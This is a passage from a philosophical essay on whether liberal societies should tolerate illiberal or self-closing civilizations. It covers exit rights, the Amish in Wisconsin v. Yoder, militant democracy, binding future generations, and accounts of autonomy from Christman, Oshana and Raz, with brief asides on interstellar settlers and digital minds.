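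Mulligan (2015) concludes in *The Limits of Liberal Tolerance* that liberal states should not tolerate illiberal ones. He argues that people can reasonably build their lives around many different goods, and that only a liberal state leaves room for all of these lives. A devout believer may flourish under a government that enforces her religion, but only because she happens to agree with it. Mulligan also considers whether 200 different illiberal states could together offer as much variety as liberal ones. He replies that people would have to be able to move freely among them, and that even 200 states could not accommodate every unusual plan of life, whereas a single liberal state could.

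Mulligan's conclusion is less aggressive than it sounds, because he counts criticism and offers of closer relations as ways of expressing intolerance, and would use only peaceful methods against Kazanistan. If toleration means not interfering, people can criticize Kazanistan and still tolerate it. Mulligan's real disagreement with Rawls is about peaceful pressure. To show that intervention is not wrong in itself, he cites interventions that are just, such as economic sanctions against North Korea. But North Korea murders and tortures people, so the example is weak support for pressuring a country that reserves high office for Muslims.

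### Mill and the Mormons

In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill defended the Mormons partly because he believed that by leaving they had conceded more than anyone could justly demand. Mobs had killed their founder and driven his followers from their homes, and the Mormons had then moved to a remote desert. Mill thought they were the first to make it habitable, overlooking the Utes and Shoshone who already lived in the region.

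Mill would leave the Mormons alone as long as they kept peace with other nations, the dissatisfied had "perfect freedom of departure," and the sufferers did not ask for outside help. Other countries did not have to recognize Mormon marriages, and anyone could send missionaries to preach against them.

Illiberal descendants who settled an empty planet could quote much of this in their defence. But the condition that dissenters be free to leave is demanding, and the Mormons of the 1850s probably did not meet it. A wife with children and no money of her own would have had to cross hundreds of miles of desert or mountains. Mill himself observed that women everywhere learned to think of marriage as the one thing they needed, and a woman who had learned this might never seriously consider leaving. If she wanted outside help, she would need a way to ask for it without her husband or neighbours stopping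 her.

The later history supports some of Mill's caution. The US Congress banned polygamy in the territories in 1862, and the Mormon church officially gave it up in 1890 after years of prosecutions and property seizures. Coercion therefore changed at least the church's official policy. But an 1887 law against polygamy also took the vote from the women of Utah, who had held it since 1870. The vote was their best means of saying whether they wanted the rescue that Congress was supposedly providing.

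### Is freedom to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks even less of illiberal groups than Mill did. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that a group's authority rests on its members' acquiescence, so the essential freedom of members is the freedom to leave. The group doesn't have to be democratic or value individual choice. His ideal society is an archipelago of many communities, each living under its own authority and none entitled to rule the rest.

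In *Cultural Toleration* (1997), Kukathas accepted that some communities might leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages or refuse conventional medical treatment. He defends tolerating them partly because any authority strong enough to correct them may itself be wrong, and its mistakes would do more damage because everyone would be under it. Hanson similarly fears any power strong enough to control everyone's values.

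Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, objects in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that people have little freedom to leave if their group has denied them literacy and knowledge of the outside world. He supports measures that protect a minority from the majority, such as land rights, but opposes a group's restrictions on its members' basic liberties. Yet he is reluctant to let outsiders remove those restrictions by force. He would treat an indigenous nation much like a foreign country, supporting its internal reformers and reserving coercion for gross violations such as slavery. So he condemns many practices that Kukathas would tolerate, but the two disagree less about when to use force.

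The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal cultures, girls get less education than boys, marry younger, and learn to see themselves mainly as wives and mothers. By the time a woman wants to leave, she may have several children and no income. Her difficulty leaving also gives her less influence within the group, because leaders have more reason to listen to members who can credibly threaten to leave.

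Okin had another objection that applies even when leaving is easy. A woman may love her religion, her language and her family, and want equal treatment without giving them up. Telling her she can leave doesn't answer her complaint. Kukathas can reply that other members may also love the community as it is, and that she has no right to make them change. This is a poor reply if she wants them to stop taking her wages, though it would be a good one if she wanted them to admire her choices.

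In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British political theorist Brian Barry distinguished several kinds of loss that people may face when they leave a group. Someone who leaves a church will lose its sacraments, and nobody can prevent that. Her former friends may also avoid her, which they have a right to do. But Barry thought a liberal state could act to reduce further losses that a group has no right to impose. Some difficult cases involve Hutterites, Christians who own property in common. In 1970, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony after joining another church had no claim to a share of its assets, despite their years of work there. A member who knows he will leave with nothing has a strong reason to keep quiet about his doubts.

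The critics are right that people aren't free to leave just because no one stops them. But outsiders who must guarantee schools, money and safe passage need access to the community and some power over it. Kukathas's worry about that power is more serious when the community is a whole civilization.

Letting dissenters leave can also help a repressive government survive. In 1980, Cuba allowed about 125,000 people to sail from Mariel, which removed many discontented citizens without changing the political system. If the dissenting 5% all leave the illiberal civilization, those who remain may be more content, but children born later will find fewer people willing to argue with the government.

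### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who live apart from much of modern society, are a real test of these arguments. According to Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but Jonas Yoder and two other fathers kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of high school. The Amish accepted school up to the eighth grade because their children needed to read the Bible, run farms and deal with outsiders, but they feared that high school would draw the children away from their faith. A local court fined each father $5.

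In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the parents on grounds of religious freedom. Only Justice William O. Douglas dissented, in part, complaining that his colleagues had considered the interests of the parents and the state but not those of the children. Foster (2009) recounts in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* that Douglas insisted the children had constitutional interests of their own. He accepted the ruling in Frieda Yoder's case because she had testified that she agreed with her father. He wanted the courts to hear from the other two children as well, because a child might hope to become a pianist or an astronaut.

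Three justices rejected Douglas's argument. Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, notes that Potter Stewart found no evidence that the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. But nobody had asked two of the children, so there was little evidence to find. Asking is a weak safeguard anyway, since most 14-year-olds from a close religious community will repeat what they learned there. It would mainly help a child who already disagreed and was brave enough to say so in court.

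Byron White supported the parents but, as Morgan reports, observed that many Amish children left the community when they grew up and had to make their way in the wider world. White thought the case would have been very different if the parents had refused all schooling. The dispute was over one or two extra years for children who could already read, write and do arithmetic. Missing those years makes it harder to become an oceanographer, but someone who leaves at 18 can find work and go back to school.

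The Amish baptize people only when they are old enough to choose, and they generally do not shun those who leave before baptism. Most young people stay, which defenders can take as a sign that they are happy and critics as a sign that they lack the education to leave. Since the number who stay is consistent with both explanations, it would be more useful to know how those who leave fare and whether better-educated members leave more often.

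Illiberal descendants cannot rely on *Yoder* if they control everything around them. An Amish teenager who leaves home finds a much larger society nearby, with jobs, colleges, courts and people who speak English. Kukathas himself accepted that real freedom to leave depends on a wider society open to those who leave. If everyone on Earth were Amish, the same schooling rule would give a dissatisfied child much less freedom.

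### What makes leaving possible

These disputes suggest four conditions for a real exit right:

1. Members know about other ways of living.
2. They have the means to travel.
3. Somewhere else will admit them.
4. Their minds are able to want to go.

Most Amish adults satisfy them reasonably well. Children, people separated by interstellar distances and minds that run on hardware others own have more trouble.

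Children depend on adults for most of what they know, so a community that intends to let them leave has to teach them something about life elsewhere. Settlers around another star would depend on signals for news of us. Even the nearest star system to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so that news would be more than four years old, and a government that controlled the receivers could censor it. A digital mind would be even easier to deceive, because its owner may control everything it perceives and could falsely show it an outside world in ruins. It needs some source of information that the owner cannot alter.

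A six-year-old cannot leave her community on her own. A right to leave that she can use only when she is older cannot excuse what the community does to her in the meantime, so children need protections that do not depend on leaving.

Even adults would have to wait a long time to reach another star. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, a trip from the Sun to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years. At a tenth of the speed of light it would take 42 years, so a dissenter who left at 20 would arrive at 62. A civilization could make leaving more realistic by giving dissenters nearby territory where they could live under their own laws.

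Digital minds might travel as signals at the speed of light. But if a mind's owner sends a copy and keeps the original running, the original has not escaped. If the owner deletes the original, some minds will regard the journey as death. An owner who offers only these two choices has not given those minds an acceptable way to leave.

Rawls considered the objection that a right to emigrate is pointless if no country has to accept the emigrant. He replied that many rights, including the right to marry, need a second willing person. The comparison works if a migrant can try several countries, but someone rejected by all of them remains under the government she wanted to escape. If our illiberal civilization had 10 billion members, the dissenting 5% would be 500 million potential migrants. If they could reach no other civilization, permission to leave would not help them.

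A child needs a caregiver as well as a place to live. A digital mind needs a computer and power for as long as it exists. If its new host can switch it off at will, it has only changed masters, so it needs either its own hardware or legal protection from the host.

Freedom to leave depends on whether people could come to want something else if life at home became bad for them. People who love their homes are not prisoners, even though their upbringing helps explain that love. But a child who has learned that outsiders will kill her may be unable to consider leaving, however miserable she is. People on an isolated planet may never think of leaving because they have never met anyone who lives differently, but better information could change that.

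Information would not help a digital mind whose owner erased every wish to leave, or restored an earlier copy whenever it began to have doubts. Kukathas would probably resist this fourth condition, that members be able to want to leave, since it comes close to requiring groups to cultivate autonomy. But the condition can be much weaker than that, because a community can raise its children to be devout and obedient without editing their minds to make dissatisfaction impossible. If it does edit them, its members might never leave, even if it opens its borders, pays for travel and finds a willing host.

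## May a civilization give up its power to change its mind?

In the closure case as first described, the 95% ban departure as well as elections and dissent. These bans prevent everyone, including the 95%, from using the right of self-determination again, even though the 95% can say that they used that right to impose them, as any people does when it chooses a constitution.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

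John Stuart Mill discussed a similar choice made by a single person. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he noted that England and most other countries he considered civilized would not enforce a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery. Mill approved, even though the man might be harming only himself.

Mill argued that if a man chooses a way of life and sticks to it when he could stop, he probably finds it desirable or at least bearable. We can't infer this about a man who has sold himself into slavery, because he can't leave. Mill also argued that we let people run their own lives out of regard for their liberty, and this man would be using his liberty to give it up for good. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone "should be free not to be free".

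The argument about evidence applies well to a civilization that gives up its power to change its mind. If 95% of people vote for the new order, that is strong evidence that they want it at the time. Thirty years later, when they cannot vote, complain or leave, their obedience is almost no evidence that they still want it.

The argument about liberty is easier to dispute. A dying woman who chooses an assisted death also gives up all her future liberty, and many liberals would let her. Mill's defenders can reply that no one will control her after she dies, whereas a slave may live for decades under a master he has come to hate. If they are right, the main objection to the slave contract is that someone else will control the rest of the slave's life, and the same objection can be made against the closure case.

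### Doesn't every promise give up some freedom?

The law holds tenants to one-year leases and soldiers to four-year enlistments even when they change their minds. If it may do that, it is fair to ask why it may not hold people to a bigger agreement.

Mill anticipated this objection. He thought his reasons applied far beyond slavery, though he accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their freedom. But he argued that people whose agreement affects nobody else should be able to release one another from it. Even without such a release, he doubted that any contract, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to back out of.

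The Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt had gone further. He held that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to. Mill thought this was too simple, because a husband who has encouraged his wife to build her life around him owes her something even if the law lets him go, and the couple owe something to any children they have. But Mill denied that these obligations could require a spouse to stay no matter how unhappy the marriage made them.

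Even promises called perpetual usually have a way out. A Catholic nun takes temporary vows for several years before her final ones, and the Church can release her even from the final vows. A master can free his slave. In the closure case, the citizens have made their promise to one another, so they should be able to release one another. But if they all came to regret the vote, the ban on dissent would stop them from saying so.

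Mill extended individual liberty to groups, whose members may settle by mutual agreement whatever concerns only themselves. The closure vote is not such an agreement, because 5% of the population refused and their children had no vote. Mill complained that many parents treated a child as literally part of themselves, and insisted that a person "ought not to be free to do as he likes in acting for another". He wanted the state to ensure that all children were educated, but opposed letting it run most of the schools, since they would mould children into whatever shape pleased those in power. He counted "the majority of the existing generation" among the powers that might do this.

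### The paradox of democracy

Popper's paradox of democracy, in which a majority chooses a tyrant, is a problem for anyone who thinks the majority should always rule. Such a person seems bound to accept the tyrant, because the majority chose him, but also to oppose him, because he will end majority rule. In the note reprinted as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*, Popper (1945) credited the philosopher Leonard Nelson with first suggesting the paradox. Popper thought similar problems arose for every theory that gives some person or group the final right to rule. For instance, if the wisest person should rule, that person may wisely decide that somebody else should.

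Popper escaped the paradox by denying that the majority has any such right. He asked for a government that protects people equally, tolerates those who tolerate others, and answers to the public. He recommended majority voting as "the best, though not infallible, means" of controlling such a government. In a later article, *The open society and its enemies revisited*, he complained that readers had not grasped how much this differed from the old idea of democracy as rule by the people.

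If Popper is right, the 95% have used a vote to end the accountable government that votes are meant to protect, and the size of their majority gives them no special authority to do it. His solution is persuasive to people who already want an accountable government, but the 95% no longer want one and would say that he has assumed what they deny.

### Kelsen and Loewenstein

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that democrats had to accept the risk that a democracy would abolish itself. *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) traces this view largely to his relativism. Kelsen believed that nobody could prove that any political value was absolutely right. He concluded that every opinion deserved an equal hearing, and that a social order should match the wishes of as many people as possible. In his view, the law could forbid violence but should not restrict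 the peaceful expression of opinions, even those hostile to democracy.

In 1932, with the Nazis close to power, Kelsen wrote that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy". He thought democrats should stay faithful to their flag "even when the ship is sinking" and hope that the idea of liberty would revive. The University of Cologne dismissed him the next year, but he still held this view after the war.

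Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who emigrated to the United States, drew the opposite lesson from the same events. He called for "militant democracy", in which a state restricts the political rights of movements that would use those rights to destroy it. He thought nobody could blame a democracy for using "a modicum of the coercion" that its enemies would use without hesitation. He also doubted that democrats could stir up emotion as well as fascists could, which made legal restrictions more important.

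The Weimar Republic is a less clear example of democratic suicide than people often suppose. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and their best result was about 37%, in July 1932. When parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws by himself in March 1933, the government had already arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, and stormtroopers were in the building. Loewenstein's measures might have worked against a minority like this, but they would be much less useful against 95% of a population. If the remaining 5% banned the majority's parties and took over the government, they might save some valuable liberties, but Kelsen would be right that they had not saved democracy.

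Kelsen's argument gives the 95% only limited support, though. He said that a minority must have "a full opportunity of becoming the majority", and he described democracy as a continuing discussion between the two. The closure vote ends that discussion, so a follower of Kelsen could hold that nobody may stop the vote by force and still deny that people born later have any duty to obey the result.

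Baume and Ragazzoni point out that Kelsen's theory depends on a distinction between opinions and actions that he never managed to draw. Campaigning for the closure vote, for example, expresses an opinion, but the vote itself silences people. They also object that some minorities, such as religious or linguistic ones, have no realistic prospect of becoming the majority, so Kelsen's assurance is worth little to them even in an open democracy.

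Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman have revived part of Kelsen's case. They argue, according to Baume and Ragazzoni, that any decision about who counts as an enemy of democracy is partly arbitrary, and that governments can use such decisions to exclude ordinary rivals. West Germany, for example, kept some people with far-left sympathies out of civil service jobs. Baume and Ragazzoni think a democracy has to choose between two real risks, because its enemies may take over if it does nothing, and its government may misuse any power it is given to stop them.

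### Article 79(3) and *Refah Partisi*

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, is meant to stop the country from giving up its power to change its mind. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that would affect the principles of Articles 1 and 20, the division of the country into states, or the states' role in making federal laws. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which the people hold power and exercise it through elections. Even if 95% of Germans wanted to abolish elections, they could not lawfully do so by amendment. Article 146 says that the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and lawyers disagree about whether the limits in Article 79(3) would still apply.

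Article 79(3) is itself an attempt to bind later generations. A council with 65 voting members drafted the Basic Law, and no referendum followed. People may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in, which William MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox.

In 1861, the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have prevented any future amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. It would have removed a lawful way to end a terrible wrong. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law leaves Germans free to change their taxes, alliances and religion, and mostly protects the means by which they change things. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it doesn't justify everything in Article 79(3). The article also protects Germany's division into states, which elections don't require, since France holds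 them without German-style states.

*Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003) raised the question of whether a government may act before a majority has voted. Refah, the Islamist Welfare Party, won about 22% of the vote in 1995 and led a coalition government the following year. A poll in January 1997 suggested that it would win 38% in an immediate election and might win 67% about four years later. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party in 1998, removed several of its leaders from parliament, including former prime minister Necmettin Erbakan, and barred them from joining any other party for five years.

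The European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the ban on Refah. It ruled that a party may campaign to change a state's constitution if its methods are lawful and democratic and the change is compatible with basic democratic principles. The judges concluded from the leaders' statements that Refah wanted Islamic law and separate legal systems for different religious communities, and had not clearly ruled out force. They held that a state doesn't have to wait until such a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans.

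The case for the ban was speculative. Refah had already led a government for a year without introducing these policies, and much of the evidence was speeches, some several years old. The judges thought Refah would be more dangerous if it no longer needed coalition partners, which is plausible but hard to test. The ban also did not keep Refah's politicians out of power for long. Some of them, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had founded a new party that won the Turkish election three months before the judgment. In the closure case, the majority's intentions are clear because they have already voted for closure, but by then it is too late to ban their party.

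### Can one generation bind the next?

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use somebody else's property for a time without damaging it (Dees 2023, *A Partnership for the Ages*). Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He thought it was not enough for later people to be able to repeal a law they disliked, because repeal is difficult and powerful interests get in the way.

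Madison raised sensible objections. He warned that expiring laws would cause fights over property and leave gaps in government. He also thought that some debts, such as those from a war of independence, pay for things that benefit later generations. Finally, he argued that people who can repeal a law but don't may reasonably be taken to accept it. This last argument defends most old constitutions well, but it doesn't apply to the 95%, because leaving a law in place can count as accepting it only if people had the power to repeal it.

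In a letter of 1813 that Dees quotes, Jefferson compared each generation to a separate nation. He argued that its majority may bind its own members but has no right to bind the next generation "more than the inhabitants of another country". Article 28 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1793 likewise declared that a people always has the right to review, reform and change its constitution, and that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. The accompanying constitution never took effect, because the revolutionary government suspended it within months. Jefferson did not live by his principle either. He held people in slavery, and their children inherited that status from their mothers.

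The English Parliament tried to bind later generations in 1689, when it promised William and Mary and their successors the obedience of the people and their posterity "for ever". Edmund Burke defended this promise. Thomas Paine replied that the dead and the unborn are both "nonentities", so it makes no sense for one to control the other until the end of time. Paine's reply proves too much, as Dees points out. If people who don't exist can have no claims, then the unborn have none either, and the 95% cannot wrong them.

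Dees answers that future people will have interests, which our actions now can affect. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, goes further and argues that even people in the distant future have some rights now, as "expected persons". Dees's more modest claim is enough here. Someone who buries a bomb with a hundred-year timer does wrong even if all her victims are born after her death.

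Dees also proposes a rule of reciprocity, under which no generation should impose an obligation on another that it would not accept itself. The 95% break this rule because they changed the constitution they inherited but forbid their successors to do the same. If their grandparents had voted for permanent closure, the 95% could not have held their own vote.

Dees still asks later generations to think carefully about what they would lose before they abandon a sound tradition. He thinks traditions preserve knowledge that is easy to overlook and give people a sense of belonging to something that outlasts them. But he thinks a duty to obey a tradition would leave other people in charge of later generations' lives. So the 95% can reasonably ask their descendants to consider the closed way of life seriously.

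A majority that votes for permanent closure becomes a minority of the people affected as later generations are born. Suppose 95 of 100 people vote for it, and 20 later generations of 100 people each live under it. Of the 2,100 people affected, 95 consented, or about 4.5%. After just one later generation, the share is already below half, at 95 of 200, or 47.5%. A unanimous original vote would raise the final share only to 4.8%.

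The low rate of consent in this calculation can't be what is wrong with closure, because a democracy could have the same rate. If 95 of 100 people founded a democracy that lasted equally long, they would also be 4.5% of everyone who lived in it. The difference that matters is that only people born into the democracy can vote to change it.

The 95% might predict that their descendants will agree with them. If 95% of every generation would have voted for closure, 1,995 of the 2,100 would support it. But then each generation could hold its own vote and get the same result. Making closure permanent, like banning people from leaving, would therefore restrain only those who disagreed.

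The calculation also assumes that new people keep arriving. If the original 100 lived forever and had no children, the 95 would remain 95% of the population. The objections to closure would then be that it coerces the other 5 and that the 95 may come to regret it.

### Schmidt's long-term liberalism

In *The Freedom of Future People*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt (2023) defends "long-term liberalism", which makes freedom a central goal of institutions, policies and social norms, and often gives particular weight to how much freedom people will have in the distant future. On his account, a person is free to do something only if she is actually able to do it, and she has more freedom overall when she has more options or better ones.

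Schmidt thinks we have reason to promote freedom, which he interprets as increasing the total while giving extra weight to gains for people who have little of it. He thinks we may also have reason to respect freedom. On this he follows the philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti, who thinks we must guarantee each person, including people not yet born, a certain measure of freedom. Schmidt adds that we should not severely reduce anyone's freedom without justification, even if she would still have enough.

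Schmidt also assumes that respect for freedom gives us a reason not to create people who will have very little freedom, but no reason to create people who will have a lot. So if the 95% closed their society and then had no children, they would not violate any duty of respect to later generations. By contrast, on his assumptions, the reason to promote freedom does favour creating very free people.

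Long-term liberalism supports denying the 95% their permanent ban, because they would lose only one option while everyone born later would keep many. Schmidt mentions a real case with a similar trade-off, in which Germany's Constitutional Court rejected part of the government's climate law. The law postponed too much of the work of cutting emissions, and so put too great a burden on people's later freedom.

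Schmidt's way of measuring freedom causes a problem, however. Suppose the closed society is rich and its members have excellent health, large homes and hundreds of hobbies to choose from, while people in a neighbouring democracy are poor and often ill. If freedom depends on how many good things people can do, the closed society might count as freer. Schmidt could reply that voting, dissent and departure are especially valuable options, but he would have to explain how much more they count than options such as hobbies. The duty to give each person enough freedom looks more promising. We could say that nobody has enough without some means of challenging her rulers, whatever else she can do.

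People who don't want freedom are a harder case. Schmidt argues that freedom, like money, is valuable because it helps people get what they want, even when they don't yet know what that will be. He cites research suggesting that people underestimate how much they will change. He also thinks that people in free societies learn from one another's experiments, and that these lessons become more valuable the longer there is to use them. These arguments apply even to people who don't want freedom now, such as a man who has never wished to leave his village but may wish to at 50.

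Schmidt bases his case on the usefulness of freedom, though, and the ability to vote or leave would bring little direct benefit to descendants so contented that nobody would want to do either for a thousand years. Schmidt still has a reply based on uncertainty. He grants that a fundamentalist theocracy has some small chance of being the best political system, but on many credible moral views it would be far worse than a liberal democracy. Contented people can be wrong about which system is best, and they are less likely to find out if nobody is allowed to disagree.

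An unwanted option also usually does little harm to the people who have it. People who never vote lose almost nothing by having the right to. The exception is an option that other people might use to start a war.

### Could a closed society be worth it?

The best argument for permitting closure is that it could let a society end repeated civil wars. Suppose two religious factions have fought a war after every few elections for 300 years, each because it fears what the other would do in power. At last, almost everyone accepts a common faith and a governing council, and they agree never to reopen the question. Both sides can disarm only because the agreement is permanent, since they would keep their rifles if it expired after 19 years.

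Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who had set up a sovereign could not later change the form of government without the sovereign's permission. He thought this because he was writing soon after the English Civil War and saw a return to war as the alternative. But he also held that people cannot give up the right to resist someone who tries to kill them.

The common faith adds another reason, because if the citizens believe that doubt leads to eternal suffering, they will see a grandchild's freedom to doubt as a terrible danger to her. People with no interest in religion might still be glad to see elections end. These are serious goods, and a liberal who has lived only in peaceful countries may undervalue them.

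A revocable closure would secure much of this. Citizens might ban party politics for 30 years and then vote on whether to renew the ban, which would give most adults a long rest from campaigning. Believers could practise their faith all their lives, much as a nun can renew her temporary vows until she is ready to make them final. They could not guarantee that their grandchildren would do the same, but no commitment that bound only themselves could guarantee that.

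Peace is the hardest of these goods to secure in this way, but the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 gives some grounds for hope. People had been killing each other over whether Northern Ireland should belong to the United Kingdom or to a united Ireland, and the agreement did not settle that question permanently. A majority in Northern Ireland can vote to join a united Ireland, provided that voters in the Republic agree, and such votes must be at least seven years apart. The power-sharing government has collapsed several times, but violence on the old scale has not returned. A single case cannot prove much, but a faction that would have little hope except in revolt if the question were closed permanently has a reason to wait if it may win a later vote.

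For a closure to be revocable, citizens would need a long period of open debate before the next vote, and access to books and records that the council dislikes. If the government banned dissent until the day before the vote, the result would mostly reflect what people had been allowed to hear. Someone other than the council would have to run the vote, since its members would want to keep their jobs. Barrett and Schmidt note that a small group which controls a country's wealth may capture its politics and then use that power to extract more wealth. A temporary closure could become permanent in this way.

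Even a well-run vote may sometimes restart the war. The generation alive then could postpone the vote, but the danger of war in their own time gives them no reason to decide for people a thousand years later, who may have forgotten what the factions were fighting about. The factions could also make a much smaller promise permanent. If each side fears persecution by the other, they could permanently outlaw religious persecution and disband both armies, and still hold elections.

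## Is respect for self-determination neutral between values?

Most objections to permanent closure assume that people ought to be able to change their minds. The 95% could answer that this is just one more opinion about how to live. They care more about peace or obedience to God, and they might ask why outsiders who promise to respect whatever a civilization chooses object to this choice.

The question is awkward for anyone who approves of values because of how people chose them, a view called procedural endorsement. On this view, descendants may devote themselves to prayer, sand or paperclips as long as they choose under the right conditions. Those conditions might be that people have accurate information, are free to dissent, and can revise the choice later.

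A civilization could also settle its values by asking the oldest person alive, consulting an oracle or drawing lots. Someone who insists on A instead presumably values autonomy, and so thinks that people should form and question their own ends. Descendants who trust the oracle may not think so. If we disapprove of them for ignoring A, we judge them by a value they reject, which procedural endorsement was supposed to avoid.

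### Free people who choose to end free choice

Suppose one generation satisfies A completely. Its members are well informed, argue for years, hear every critic, and then adopt values that include abolishing A. Their children learn the same values, hear no others and have no power to change them. If we approve values only when people choose them under A, we get this result:

1. Generation 1 chose its values under A, so we should approve of its having them.
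2. Those values include abolishing A, so Generation 2 grows up without it.
3. Generation 2 has the same values but never chose them under A, so we should not approve of its having them.

Therefore we should approve of a choice and disapprove of the result that the choosers intended.

The two judgments don't strictly contradict each other, because they are about different generations. A doctor can respect a patient's refusal of treatment and still think the patient will be worse off. But an outsider who has to decide on the day of the vote whether to respect the closure can't act on both.

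She faces a trilemma. She could approve only choices that preserve A, but the closure would then fail from the start because of what the voters chose, so she would be making a substantive judgment about their values. She could instead honour Generation 1's choice forever, which would give self-determination to the people who happened to vote and deny it to everyone born later. Or she could drop A and treat any values that people hold as their own choice. A dictator who conditioned every child to love him could then claim the same respect as a people that had debated freely.

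She might try to avoid this problem by asking what Generation 2 would choose if it had A. If its members would keep their values after hearing the critics, perhaps it doesn't matter that they never heard them. The question is sensible, but nobody in a closed society can answer it, because that would require the debate that the society bans. The hypothetical test also still relies on A. Believers in the oracle could ask why we care what people would choose after free debate rather than after a visit to the oracle.

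The same puzzle can arise within one life. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined someone who agrees to lifelong slavery in return for $10 million, paid to his family or a charity. Feinberg accepted that this person would not live autonomously afterwards, but argued that he would have chosen that life autonomously and that anyone who stopped him would infringe his autonomy at the time of the choice. Andrew Jason Cohen, in *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders*, agrees. He would have the state tolerate even voluntary slavery or a voluntary lobotomy, provided a strict test showed that the person was competent and well informed. He thinks it illiberal to force people to be autonomous.

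Cohen therefore honours the first choice. This is easier to defend within a single life, because the person who chose also lives with the result. His principle protects conduct only if everyone it harms has consented, so he would have to tolerate the closure only if everyone voted for it and nobody had children.

### Oshana's voluntary slave

Many philosophers have tried to define autonomy so that it favours no particular way of life, which might let someone keep A and stay neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most accounts require competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, meaning that a person's values are really her own. On a procedural account, authenticity depends on how a person came to have her values or how she regards them, not on what they are.

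John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, defends an account of this kind. He asks whether a person would feel alienated from a trait, meaning that she would want to repudiate and resist it, if she reflected on it and on how she acquired it. In his example, a revolutionary is devoted to her cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, she is not autonomous with respect to it. A woman who thinks her parents were too strict but accepts the person she became is autonomous. On this account, even a soldier who has sworn unconditional obedience to his superiors could be autonomous. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*, Christman regards accounts that rule out such commitments as perfectionist, meaning roughly that they impose an ideal of how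 to live.

Marina Oshana, another American philosopher, thinks autonomy requires more than this. In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), she imagines a man who willingly becomes a slave and never regrets it. Christman's test seems to count him as autonomous, since he accepts his condition. Oshana denies that he is, because someone else now has the authority to decide how he lives, and even a kind master could change his mind about how to use it.

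Oshana later applied the same reasoning to an imagined woman in Afghanistan under the Taliban who embraces subservience as a religious duty, a case Ranjoo Seodu Herr recounts in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*. The woman may think critically and have no psychological problem, but she can't support herself, travel alone or have legal custody of her children. Oshana allows that the woman's original decision might have been autonomous, but says her life since then has not been.

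On Oshana's view, a person can stop being autonomous simply by choosing to live under someone else's authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia article points out a drawback of this view, which is that it makes autonomy no longer neutral between ways of life. Oshana accepts that her account is perfectionist in a sense. She also thinks other considerations can outweigh our commitment to autonomy, so she can deny that the slave is autonomous without concluding that somebody should free him.

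Christman would say that members of Generation 1 may remain autonomous under the ban if they would still accept it on reflection, while Oshana would say that they lose their autonomy when the ban takes effect. The two would probably disagree less about Generation 2. Christman doesn't count a person's reflection if something has distorted it, and one of his examples is an education that leaves people very little chance to raise questions. A society that bans dissent will almost certainly educate its children that way. So Christman's account also gives reason to doubt that Generation 2 is autonomous, and it too requires something that the 95% reject, namely schools where children can ask whether the closure was a good idea.

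Defining autonomy carefully therefore doesn't remove the trilemma, and it isn't clear that philosophers can agree on a definition. Khader (2020) points out that they have conflicting intuitions about the central cases. Some think a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement is a model of autonomy, while others think racism has diminished her autonomy. The dispute continues, and Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, defends accounts like Oshana's against the charge that they invite paternalism.

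### Raz accepts the commitment

Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher who taught at Oxford, rejected attempts to base political philosophy on neutrality about human goods, according to a memoir published by the British Academy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that people should be part authors of their own lives, which requires suitable mental abilities, independence from other people's coercion and manipulation, and a good range of options.

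Two of his examples explain the last requirement. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough food to survive but can decide only things like when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman on a desert island spends every moment escaping a fierce animal. Nobody is giving either of them orders, but neither is autonomous in Raz's sense, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman has to think only about staying alive.

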